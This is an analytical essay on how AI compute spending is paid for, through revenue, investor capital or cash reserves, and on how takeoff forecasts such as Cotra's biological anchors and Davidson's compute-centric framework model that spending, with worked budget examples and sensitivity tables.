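# Revenue-financed versus capital-market-financed AI compute spending in takeoff models

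## How AI compute is paid for and why takeoff models must assume an answer

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of human work to automating nearly all of it. A takeoff model uses equations to estimate how long that period will last. The modeler supplies starting values, such as how much computing power the leading AI companies (the "labs") have and how fast their algorithms improve, and a simulation projects them forward year by year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counted the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead measures from an AI that can do all of a lab's coding to one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. *Risk Ceilings and Development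 Deadlines* (2026) gives the group's estimate as 1.5 years, if labs keep their usual allocation of computing power and face no regulation.

Most of these takeoff models depend on compute, meaning specialized chips and the data centers and electricity needed to run them, partly because of the historical record. The compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. From 2019 to 2025, the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats growth in compute as the likely driver. The correlation doesn't establish that compute caused the improvement, because algorithms were improving over the same years. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also use compute.

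Modelers usually fold both influences into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Davidson's version has three factors:

effective compute = dollars spent × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

To predict when full automation will arrive, a modeler has to assume how spending on compute will change. Suppose that in one year a lab doubles its spending, chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar, and algorithms become twice as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.3 × 2, or 5.2. With flat spending, it grows by a factor of 2.6. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. Getting from 20% to full automation would take about five and a half years if effective compute grew by a factor of 5.2 each year, and nearly ten years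 if it grew by a factor of 2.6.

Spending on compute is also part of a feedback loop. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) describe better AI bringing in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* draws nearly the same loop but runs it through "economic impact" and then "investment". The difference is substantive because revenue arrives only when customers pay, while investment can arrive years earlier.

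Some takeoffs would be too fast for labs to raise money, build a data center and fill it with chips while they are under way. In most simulations of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), most of the progress toward human-level AI comes from software, and the fastest runs go from fully automated AI research to superintelligence in months. Funding would then matter earlier, by determining how many chips the labs own or rent when the fast phase begins. In other runs, the acceleration fizzles out and AI needs further growth in compute to get the rest of the way, so funding matters during the takeoff as well.

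### The budget identity

A lab spends money on three broad things. Inference compute is the computing power that runs finished models for users. Research compute goes into experiments and training. Other costs include salaries, data, offices and interest. The cash for all this can come from revenue, from new outside capital (investors' money or loans, less any repayments), or from cash that the lab already holds. Over any year the two sides must match:

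inference compute + research compute + other costs = revenue + new outside capital + drawdown of cash

or, in symbols,

I + R + O = Y + F + D.

If the lab adds to its cash pile, D is negative. The first two terms, I + R, are the lab's compute budget, which is what it spends in a year buying or renting computing power.

A hypothetical lab with $10 billion in revenue spends $12 billion on compute ($4 billion for inference and $8 billion for research) and $3 billion on everything else. Its compute spending alone exceeds its revenue. The lab covers the $5 billion shortfall with $4 billion from investors and $1 billion from its own cash.

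Its inference gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to run the models that earned it, is 60%: $6 billion out of $10 billion. Analysts often work backward from the margin to the inference bill, as Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, did for Anthropic's 2025 accounts. Writing m for the margin, inference compute is (1 − m)Y, and the identity rearranges to

R = mY − O + F + D.

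This version of the identity is the useful one for a modeler. Revenue depends on how capable the AI is, and the margin and other costs change fairly slowly, which leaves research compute, outside capital and the drawdown as the unknowns. One equation cannot determine all three, and it holds whatever the lab does, so the modeler has to add a rule for how they are set.

Outside capital covers only money that reaches the lab. The share offering in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes about 801 million shares from the company, which bring it cash, and about 24 million from existing holders, which don't. The drawdown term can hide where money came from. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion in late October 2026. If Anthropic now spends that cash on chips, the year's accounts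 may show no new capital, even though investors supplied nearly all of the money.

Revenue figures can also mislead when they are run rates, meaning recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. If the invented lab took in $1.5 billion in December, its run rate is $18 billion, even though it took in only $10 billion that year. A modeler who sets a fast-growing lab's spending equal to its run rate therefore lets the lab spend money that customers have not yet paid. Companies also calculate run rates differently. According to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and its monthly subscriptions by 12. When customers buy a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price while OpenAI books only its own cut, as You and Bye point out, so the same sale makes Anthropic look larger.

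### Three ways to set spending

A year later, the invented lab's revenue has doubled to $20 billion. Its margin is still 60%, so inference costs $8 billion, and other costs have risen to $4 billion. Its spending on research compute now depends on which financing rule the model assumes.

Revenue-financed spending is compute spending limited to money that AI products have already earned. If the lab has no past earnings saved and collects each month's revenue before its bills fall due, outside capital and the drawdown are zero, and research compute is 0.6 × $20 billion − $4 billion, or $8 billion. The lab spent the same amount on research compute the year before, when its revenue was half as large but investors and savings covered $5 billion of its costs.

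*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) formally models the loop from revenue to compute. It assumes that 1% more output, which for a single firm means revenue, raises the amount of compute added each year by 1%. Leaving aside data and better algorithms, the strength of the loop is the product of two elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. These are the elasticity of revenue to capability and the elasticity of capability to training compute. If 1% more capability raises revenue by 2%, and 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.4%, the product is 0.8 and growth through this loop alone slows over time. If 1% more training compute instead raised capability by 0.6%, the product would be 1.2 and growth would speed up with no outside push.

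The one-for-one assumption requires only that spending grow in step with revenue, so a lab that raises three dollars from investors for every dollar it earns also satisfies it. The assumption rules out capital that grows faster than revenue, or that stops coming in while revenue is still growing. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their own calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect these loops to be slower than the ones inside AI research. Leaving them out is reasonable if labs have to wait for sales before buying compute, but less clearly right if investors will pay in advance.

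Capital-financed compute spending is paid for by investors or lenders who expect future returns. Suppose investors believe that a bigger training run this year will give the lab an extra $18 billion next year, after all costs, and they want a 20% return. They will advance up to $18 billion ÷ 1.2, or $15 billion. Research compute rises to $23 billion and the compute budget to $31 billion. If they expected only $6 billion, they would advance $5 billion, and research compute would be $13 billion. The lab's current sales are the same in both cases. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, is closer to this approach, since investment is determined within the model and is not tied to what AI has earned so far.

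A modeler can also extend a spending trend without specifying who pays. If compute budgets have been tripling, the lab's goes from $12 billion to $36 billion. With $8 billion of that going to inference, research compute gets $28 billion. Total spending comes to $40 billion, of which $20 billion must come from sources other than this year's revenue. Davidson's report takes roughly this approach. It assumes investment grows faster once companies and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth. According to a footnote, the money could be reinvested revenue or outside investment attracted by impressive demonstrations. Davidson models neither source in detail and estimates the overall growth rate directly.

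There is a decent case for extrapolating past growth in spending, because that growth can be measured, while investors' expectations mostly cannot, and the trend already reflects whatever mix of funding produced it. The problem arises when the trend implies sums that no payer could supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a future point where the top labs already use most of the world's AI compute and can no longer grow by taking a larger share. For the labs to keep quadrupling their compute every year after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centers annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI itself speeds up economic growth dramatically.

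### Renting compute and owning it

The identity counts a dollar of compute the same whether the lab buys chips or rents them, but the timing of payment is very different. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and then $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. An owner therefore needs nearly all of the money before the first chip runs, while a tenant pays over time. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own what they use.

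Describing the owners' accounts requires three more terms. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it invests in new assets. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. Suppose the invented lab rents all $12 billion of its first-year compute from one invented cloud company. The cloud company also collects $38 billion from other customers, has running costs of $20 billion and spends $40 billion on new data centers.

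| $ billion | Lab | Cloud company | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from outside customers | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| Rent for compute | −12 | +12 | 0 |
| Other running costs | −3 | −20 | −23 |
| Operating cash flow | −5 | 30 | 25 |
| Capital expenditure | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| Free cash flow | −5 | −10 | −15 |

The lab's rent is the cloud company's revenue, so it cancels out in the last column. Adding the lab's $12 billion compute budget to the cloud company's $40 billion of capex would give $52 billion of "AI spending", but this would count the rented chips twice, once when the cloud company buys them and again when the lab rents them. A worldwide total can include purchases or rents, but not both. Double counting is easy with real companies because labs even rent from each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a rival lab, up to $15 billion a year to use its data centers.

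The last column also shows that the two businesses together spend $15 billion more than their customers pay them. That money has to come from investors, lenders or cash already in the bank. The lab's own accounts show only $5 billion of the gap, because renting moved most of the need for capital to the landlord. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes an arrangement that moves it further, to a separate company that borrows money to buy the chips and leases them to the lab. The lab's payments over the following years repay the debt. The lab records rent but no capex. If its revenue covers the rent, it looks revenue-financed, even though every chip it uses was bought with a loan against revenue it had not yet earned.

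Whether spending counts as revenue-financed can therefore depend on which company's accounts one looks at. Spending is also harder to classify when a cloud company builds data centers with its advertising profits. It is closer to capital-financed spending because, although the company hasn't borrowed anything, the money didn't come from AI products, and shareholders are giving up cash now for returns they expect later.

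Every takeoff model with a path for compute spending uses one of the three rules or a mixture of them, often without naming it. For each of the main models, one has to work out which rule it uses and how much that speeds up or slows down the scale-up. To check which rule actual spending resembles, one can look at the accounts of Anthropic, OpenAI and the large cloud companies.

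## Cotra's biological anchors and spending capped at a share of GDP

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, released a draft report on when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, meaning one that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra was forecasting a date rather than the length of a takeoff, but still had to assume how spending would change over time. Later forecasters have reused the report's spending ceiling of 1% of GDP.

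The report has two halves, according to Epoch AI's summary. One estimates how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms. Cotra based this estimate on analogies with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32, hence the name "biological anchors". The other half estimates when an AI project could pay for that much computation. That depends on spending, computation per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms, the same three factors that make up effective compute.

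"Spending" here means the cost of compute for the single most expensive training run. This is much narrower than a lab's compute budget, which also covers inference and the experiments that come before the final run.

### Where the numbers come from

Cotra's spending path has three phases, each based on a different kind of evidence. Hadshar (2023) collected the reasoning behind them in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

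Cotra's spending forecast up to 2025 extends a recent trend. Cotra guessed that the largest unreleased training run at the time of writing had cost $2 million to $8 million, and expected the figure to double about every six months, reaching $1 billion by 2025. That would take seven to nine doublings, or roughly four years, which is consistent with the 2025 date. Cotra thought companies such as Google had the resources, and that excitement about deep learning would lead several of them to spend a few hundred million dollars on individual runs, based on promising research results or "very modest value-added".

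Cotra estimated how much a company would pay in 2040 for a whole project to build a transformative model. In the passages Hadshar quotes, Cotra starts with the cash that large technology companies held at the end of 2019. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Large technology companies tended to have a market value about ten times their cash, so close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. Cotra concluded that one company could spend "hundreds of billions" by about 2040.

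Cotra guessed that salaries, data, environments and smaller experiments would bring a project's total cost to between two and ten times that of the final training run, and settled on $100 billion for the run. If a total in the "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion to $500 billion, the final run could cost between $20 billion and $250 billion, and spending on it could double every 1.9 to 3.5 years from 2025 to 2040.

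Cotra assumed that, in the long term, spending on the largest training run could not exceed about 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, and that this GDP would grow by 3% a year. The 1% comes from a comparison with two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, or 0.3% a year. The Apollo program cost about 3.6% spread over its four peak years, or 0.9% a year, which is close to the cap. The cap is less conservative than this comparison suggests, because it covers only the largest run and not the whole project. If a project still costs two to ten times its final run, a run at the cap would imply a project costing 2% to 10% of a year's GDP, and the upper end is nearly three times Apollo's total cost.

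### Two years or two and a half

Later summaries give different doubling times for spending in the middle period. Epoch AI gives two years, starting in 2025. Hadshar also gives two years for 2025 to 2040, which Cotra derived from the $1 billion and $100 billion endpoints. But Hadshar lists the model's input as 2.5 years "from 2025 onwards", and Cotra reviewed that post and agreed with the label.

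The endpoints imply a doubling time between two and 2.5 years. A hundredfold rise in 15 years is 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.26 years, which Cotra rounded to "about two". The 2.5-year figure is better read as the initial doubling time from 2025, before the cap slows growth. It can't be an average over the whole forecast, which runs to 2100, because spending that rose from $1 billion to 1% of GDP in 2100 would double only every 6.7 years on average.

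The whole path after 2025 fits in one line. With S for the cost of the largest run in year t, d for the doubling time and G for the GDP of the largest economy,

S(t) = the smaller of $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025)/d) and 0.01 × G(t).

This is slightly simpler than Cotra's version, in which the doubling time lengthens as spending nears the cap, so spending growth slows gradually instead of dropping abruptly. Estimating when spending reaches the cap also requires a starting GDP. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, which uses Cotra's threshold, puts 1% of US GDP in 2021 at $233 billion. Growing that by 3% a year gives the bottom row.

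| $ billion | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | First year the cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2 years | 1 | 5.7 | 32 | 181 | 2043 |
| Doubling every 2.26 years | 1 | 4.6 | 22 | 100 | 2046 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 2048 |
| 1% of US GDP | 262 | 304 | 352 | 409 | |

Changing the doubling time by half a year changes the 2040 figure almost threefold, but moves the date when spending reaches the cap by only five years. The slowdown after 2025 affects that date more. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training runs had grown about threefold a year between 2009 and mid-2022. If the cost of the largest run was $1 billion in 2025 and kept growing at that rate, it would reach 1% of GDP around 2030.

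Spending contributes about as much to the forecast growth in affordable computation as hardware or algorithms do. Between 2025 and 2040, higher spending multiplies affordable computation by 100. Cheaper hardware, with prices halving every 2.5 years, multiplies it by 64, and better algorithms multiply it by between 20 and 180, depending on the anchor. Once spending reaches the cap, it grows at 3% a year and takes more than 23 years to double, so nearly all further growth in affordable computation comes from hardware and algorithms.

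### A formula without revenue

The formula does not include AI revenue. On the two-year path, the largest run costs $32 billion whether AI products earn nothing in 2035 or $500 billion. The formula therefore belongs with the models that extend a trend without specifying who pays.

The surrounding text is more specific and mostly describes capital-financed spending. Up to 2025, companies pay because the research looks promising. By 2040, they pay from cash reserves and by borrowing against their market value, which reflects expected profits. The cash came from past revenue, but in 2019 that revenue came from advertising, software and online shopping, with hardly any from AI. The precedents for spending at the cap are taxpayer-funded government programs, which nobody expected to pay back lenders.

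AI earnings enter Cotra's forecast indirectly. She expected technology companies to grow as a share of the economy "in the worlds where AI progress continues", and their borrowing power to grow with them. This creates a feedback loop from AI progress to spending, but her formula sets spending by date instead. If AI disappointed, the companies would presumably not grow as large, lenders would be warier, and the $100 billion run would arrive late or never, yet the formula would still place it around 2040. Davidson's later framework loosens this assumption by making spending respond to automation.

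Cotra's announcement of the report, *Draft report on AI timelines*, described its estimates as "very much in flux". A passage quoted in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* calls the forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithms "much more tentative and unstable" than the biological half, and invites readers to substitute their own. The critique points out that each of these three forecasts is a single guess, while the biological half has a probability distribution. The final probabilities therefore look more certain than they should, because they omit uncertainty about future spending.

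### The forecasting tournament

One check on these numbers is to compare them with other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and about thirty of them forecast the cost of compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

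Their median for 2024 was $35 million, compared with Cotra's $1 billion for 2025. Hadshar inferred a doubling time of 8.4 years from their medians for 2024 and 2050, compared with Cotra's 2.5 years. If spending started at $35 million in 2025 and grew at that slower pace, it would reach about $53 million in 2030 and $120 million in 2040, and would stay below the cap for the rest of the century.

Cotra's inputs gave a 46% chance that the computation for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050. When Hadshar replaced Cotra's inputs for spending, hardware and algorithms with the superforecasters' medians, the chance fell to 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The doubling time of spending accounted for more of the gap than any other input. The result depends on Cotra's biologically based estimates of how much computation transformative AI needs. If it needs far less,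 it becomes affordable soon under either spending path.

Cotra asked what a company could raise for an enormous prize and worked backward to a growth rate, while many of the forecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Hadshar reproduces some of the forecasters' arguments about financing. One team thought the days of "easy money" might be over, and pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. Another summarized a worry that companies would soon come to their senses about AI training costs. Arguing for higher spending, one team expected more money to flow into AI as it created new value, which is close to a revenue-financed view. The teams were forecasting a few months before ChatGPT came out, when a revenue-financed forecast would have looked bleak.

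### How both forecasts have done

Hadshar reported in July 2023 that the tournament forecast was already wrong, because an existing run had cost more than the forecast's median for the end of 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run to that date was still less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion, and Cotra had by then become less confident of a billion-dollar run by 2025.

Few estimates have been published since then, because developers seldom disclose what a run costs. The highest figure in the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, is $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, according to Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training*. That is about 5.5 times $35 million and about a fifth of $1 billion. But Google announced the model in December 2023, a year before the tournament's deadline and about two years before Cotra's, and newer models have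 probably cost more. The tournament's forecasts imply that the largest run would not cost $192 million until the mid-2040s.

The estimate also uses cloud rental prices, and Cotra thought big companies get compute for a third to a half of those prices. Google's own cost may therefore have been $64 million to $96 million, which is still about double the superforecasters' median and around the $70 million at the aggressive end of their range.

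Cotra's $1 billion forecast is harder to judge. If costs continued to grow threefold a year from $192 million in late 2023, the largest run passed $1 billion around the middle of 2025, roughly on schedule. Starting from the discounted figures, costs would have had to grow three- to fourfold a year to reach $1 billion by the end of 2025. The forecast may therefore have been right or a few times too high. The superforecasters were wrong by a wider margin. They badly underestimated how much companies would spend before AI had earned much, which is the direction of error that matters for a takeoff model.

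### A cap needs a payer

A cap on willingness to spend is hard to defend without some account of who is spending. When the draft came out, one reader questioned tying the limit to one country's GDP, since multinational companies, rather than countries, would probably pay for the largest runs. The reader estimated that a cap based on the world economy would allow two or three more doublings of spending, or four to six more years of growth at Cotra's pace. Cotra replied that a global cap had been an option, but the percentage would have had to be lower because coordination is weaker across the world than within a country. Cotra also said that national GDP offered more precedents.

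The larger difficulty is that the cap doesn't separate what a payer would want to spend from what the payer could raise. On willingness, Lennart Heim, who led work on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Fortune (2024) that capabilities would need to be "quite good" for anyone to put 1% of GDP into one run. A rough calculation supports this. On the two-year path the cap binds in 2043 at about $446 billion, and investors who want a 20% return within a year would have to expect $535 billion back after all other costs. If they expected several trillion, they would be willing to spend more than 1% of GDP, and the limit would be how much cash a company could gather for one bet.

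Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a project initiated by the US government, with compute investment at a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. Epoch AI assumed ample investment and political support, then examined whether there would be enough electricity. A share of GDP is a sensible unit for a government project, but it fits a private lab much less well because the lab's lenders care about whether that particular company can repay them.

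Cotra accepted that there was "a lot of room" for a more detailed projection and sketched one. It would calculate what a rational firm should invest from three estimates: the surplus a transformative model would create for the world, the share of that surplus the developer could keep as profit, and the size of the leading firm over time. The first two make spending depend on expected returns, as in capital-financed spending. The third could make it depend on revenue too, because Cotra suggested tying the firm's size to the profits from training smaller models. The reader thought actual spending might exceed the rational amount if the money came from a budget for exploration or philanthropy. Cotra guessed that it would more likely fall short, because companies may not be able to raise all the capital that the potential profit would justify.

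## Davidson's compute-centric framework and spending that responds to automation

The model by Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, ties spending to what AI can do, whereas Cotra's formula sets it by date. Spending grows slowly until AI is useful enough, then faster until it reaches a ceiling. Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduces a website where readers can change the inputs.

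### The trigger

Davidson places the "wake-up" at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from reorganizing their work around the AI and could do so within a year. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone doing those tasks, even if no one has been replaced yet.

Davidson put world output at about $100 trillion a year, with about half going to workers, so automating 1% of their work would be worth roughly $500 billion a year. At that rate, automating 6% would be worth about $3 trillion a year. Davidson found estimates of annual AI revenue between $10 billion and $100 billion, which suggested that AI could not yet readily automate even 1% of tasks.

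Davidson expected investment to grow faster because it looked tiny relative to AI's potential value. Companies were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI chips and software, while AI that still fell short of full automation could, in Davidson's view, add tens of trillions to output. In the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson writes that governments, militaries and technology companies will notice this by the time AI is producing that much value, and probably much earlier, after impressive demonstrations.

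The trigger comes before takeoff, which Davidson measures from the point when AI can do 20% of tasks. Spending therefore grows at the faster rate throughout takeoff, and the trigger affects takeoff's length mainly by changing how much labs scale up beforehand. If labs have already scaled up their training runs when takeoff begins, they have less room for a sudden jump afterwards.

### Four growth rates

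Leaving aside chips bought in earlier years, Davidson's model calculates the cost of the largest training run as

world output × share of output spent on chips × share of computing power used in the largest run.

Waking up raises the growth rates of the second and third factors. It also raises spending on hardware research, which makes each unit of computation cheaper, and on software research, which makes algorithms more efficient.

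| | Recent growth rate | After wake-up | Doubling time after wake-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on chips | 6% (2012–20), 18% (2018–20) | 22% | 3.2 years |
| Largest run's share of computing power | about 150% (2012–18) | 75% | 11 months |
| Hardware research spending | 4–5% | 17% | 4.1 years |
| Software research spending | about 20% | 25% | 2.8 years |

These are continuous growth rates, which Davidson uses because they can be added together. A continuous rate of 22% compounds to 25% over a year, and 75% compounds to 112%.

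The 22% is an estimate of how fast the world can build chip factories. Davidson thought that after wake-up there would be plenty of money but not enough chips. Nobody could have spent $100 billion on AI chips in 2022, because Nvidia made a large share of them and its data-center revenue was only about $10 billion. Davidson averaged rough estimates based on revenue growth at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC (15–30%), growth in wartime munitions production (20–30%) and the time it takes to build a chip factory (10–25%). He calls this and the other rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

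The largest training run's share of the world's computing power can grow much faster because it started low. In 2022 the largest run used about 0.01% of what the world's stand-alone graphics processors could compute in a year. Davidson put the realistic maximum at 10%, which a lab could reach by using 30% of the world's computing power for four months. That left room for at least a thousandfold increase, though he expected the room to shrink to between tenfold and a hundredfold by 2030. He is inconsistent about the speed of this growth, since he argues in one passage for a tenfold increase every two years, a rate of 110%, but uses 75% in the totals.

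For hardware research, Davidson looked at companies facing strong demand. Research spending had recently grown at 17% at ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and at 19% at Nvidia. He gave software research a higher rate because it was already growing at about 20% and had a smaller base.

When research spending starts growing faster, the full effect on computation per dollar is delayed. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research doubles computation per dollar about five times, while for software the figure is 1.25. But cumulative spending includes decades of earlier research, so faster growth in the annual budget changes the total only gradually. Computation per dollar would take more than ten years to reach its new growth rate.

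Davidson's framework caps world spending on chips at 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion a year. The largest training run can use at most a tenth of the computing power, so its cost can reach about 1% of world output, compared with Cotra's cap of 1% of the largest national economy. Spending on hardware research is capped at 3% of output in the full report and 1% in the summary. The caps on chip and training spending seldom matter, because in most simulations AI can do all cognitive tasks before spending reaches them.

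Davidson's model also treats growth in spending as growth in the number of chips. It leaves out the price increases that a rush of buyers would cause, so its "spending" is not quite what a lab would pay. If chip prices doubled after wake-up, labs would have to raise twice as much money to get the computing power in the forecast. Davidson calls this part of the framework "conceptually confused" and asks for suggestions.

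### Between revenue and capital

Under this rule, spending growth depends on what AI could do rather than what it earns, so the rule doesn't model revenue financing, even though AI has to prove useful before spending accelerates. Suppose that AI reaches the 6% mark in two worlds. In one, businesses adopt it quickly and pay AI companies $500 billion a year. In the other, regulation and slow adoption hold revenue to $50 billion. Chip spending grows 22% in both, so in the second world investors or other lines of business would have to cover much more of the cost.

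Davidson's model can't represent this difference because it has no delay between developing AI and deploying it, so output rises as soon as AI can do the work. If revenue arrives almost as soon as the capability does, it matters less whether customers or investors pay. With a delay of several years, labs would need outside capital to keep buying chips in the meantime, and the 22% would depend on whether they could raise it.

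AI revenue affects chip spending indirectly, through economic growth. If automation raises the growth of world output from 3% to 7%, Davidson adds the same four percentage points to the growth of chip spending. This assumption is cautious, because if chips were scarce, more than an average share of new wealth would probably go to making them. In a simplified version of the model, this added growth exceeds the original 22% only once AI has automated about 45% of cognitive tasks.

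The ceiling has more to do with what customers would pay. Wages make up roughly 60% of GDP, and Davidson reasons that a world where AI does the work of human brains might spend a similar share on renting chips. The report cuts this to 10% to allow for the other costs of running AI and for the possibility that AI labor is cheaper than human labor. So revenue is a reason for the ceiling but doesn't limit how quickly spending approaches it.

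### Where the three years come from

Davidson's median estimate, from 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, is that AI would take 2.9 years to go from 20% to 100% automation. Among the simulations that reached full automation by 2100, a tenth gave 0.8 years or less and another tenth gave 12.5 years or more.

Davidson built up to this number in stages, which help separate the effect of investment from that of AI speeding up research:

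| Version | Years from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model without AI's contribution | 12 to 14 |
| Full model with AI's contribution | 5 |
| Median of the random simulations | 3 |

The first three versions use Davidson's best-guess gap of 10,000-fold in effective compute. Letting AI automate research and the rest of the economy cuts the time from 12 or 14 years to five. The random simulations are faster still, partly because their median gap is only about 2,000-fold and partly because research is easier to automate than other work in some of them.

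AI automation therefore does more than anything else in the table to shorten the takeoff, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spending. People still invest faster after wake-up in the runs without AI's contribution, and in the runs with it, economic growth raises spending further. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, break down the growth in effective compute more directly, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Over the previous decade, spending contributed about 0.5 out of 1. During takeoff, Davidson expected spending to contribute 0.3 out of 1.3, better algorithms 0.8, and cheaper computation 0.2.

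Davidson also varied the inputs one at a time, from a value that would slow takeoff to one that would speed it up. The growth rates of investment were not among the seven inputs that mattered most. The top two were the effective compute needed for full automation and the gap between that and the effective compute needed for 20% automation. Next were how much progress slows when many researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research.

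This is decent evidence that investment growth matters less than those inputs, but the test probably understates its importance because it changes only one rate at a time. A collapse in funding would hit chips, training runs and research together. Davidson made the investment rates strongly correlated in the random simulations, reasoning that if money pours into one part of AI, it will probably pour into the others.

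Spending also matters a lot in the fastest takeoffs. Most simulations in which takeoff lasts less than a year have a small gap and plenty of room to raise the largest training run's share of computing power. One company could then buy most of Nvidia's output for a year, train a model with 100 times the computing power of the previous record, and cross most of the gap at once. It would need an enormous amount of money at short notice, probably before AI of that kind had earned much.

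### Changing one growth rate

A simple calculation shows how much the 22% matters. Effective compute has to rise by four orders of magnitude. As in Davidson's own simple version, one comes from raising the largest training run's share of computing power, and the other three have to come from chip spending, cheaper computation and better algorithms.

Without help from AI, computation per dollar grows at about 25% and the efficiency of algorithms at 31%. With chip spending at 22%, the total is 78%. A thousandfold increase is 6.91 in natural logarithms, so the time needed is

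6.91 ÷ (0.22 + 0.25 + 0.31) = 8.9 years.

Davidson's figure of about eight years comes from rounding the combined rate up. If chip spending grows at only 10% and nothing else changes, the combined rate falls to 66% and the time rises to 10.5 years.

The last column repeats the calculation, assuming AI speeds up research. It uses the slides' rates for cheaper computation and better algorithms, which together add one order of magnitude a year. The largest run's share still grows at 75%.

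| Growth rate of chip spending | Years without AI's help | Years with AI speeding up research |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (in line with world output) | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 10.5 | 2.9 |
| 22% (Davidson's estimate) | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 7.2 | 2.7 |

Davidson would have been surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%. Across that range, the length of takeoff varies by more than three years if people do all the research, but by only about three months if AI speeds it up. Using 110% instead of 75% for the growth of the largest run's share leaves the first column of results unchanged and shortens the times in the second column by at most about a tenth of a year.

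The second column understates how much spending matters because it treats the research speed-up as given. In the full model, AI speeds up research only after labs have trained systems that can do research. Slower spending delays those systems, which delays the better chips and algorithms they would produce. The example also changes only chip spending. If labs couldn't raise money for larger training runs, their share of computing power would grow more slowly too.

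Spending has a larger effect on when full automation arrives. That date is several years earlier in Davidson's model than in Cotra's. Davidson attributes about two years of the difference to faster growth in the share of world output spent on the largest training run, and about six to speed-ups from earlier AI systems.

### Objections to the investment rule

One criticism is that the timing of wake-up depends on an assumption that has little to do with investors. Davidson's model derives the effective compute needed to automate 6% of tasks from the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100%. It sets the gap between 1% and 20% at half that size, in orders of magnitude. Assuming that the hardest tasks need more compute therefore widens both gaps, which lowers the requirement for the easiest tasks. When a critic who examined the code raised the requirement for full automation a thousandfold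 and left the requirement for 20% unchanged, wake-up came about two and a half years earlier, although nothing about investors or the demand for AI had changed.

Davidson considered a lower gap as large as the upper one more plausible, but took the shortcut because, with low requirements for full automation, that gap would have implied that existing AI could already do far more than 1% of tasks. This didn't fit the revenue figures. Davidson expected other shapes for the curve to change the results somewhat, but thought the gap between 20% and 100% mattered more. This is a reasonable defense of the takeoff estimate, but it is less persuasive for the date when investment accelerates, because that date depends directly on the lower part of the curve.

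The rule also does not allow investment to fall. AI might automate a set of easy tasks, prompting a surge of investment, and then stall because the harder tasks need data that nobody has. Investors who had paid in advance for further progress would probably pull back. In Davidson's model, the trigger happens only once and cannot be reversed, so spending keeps growing towards its ceiling.

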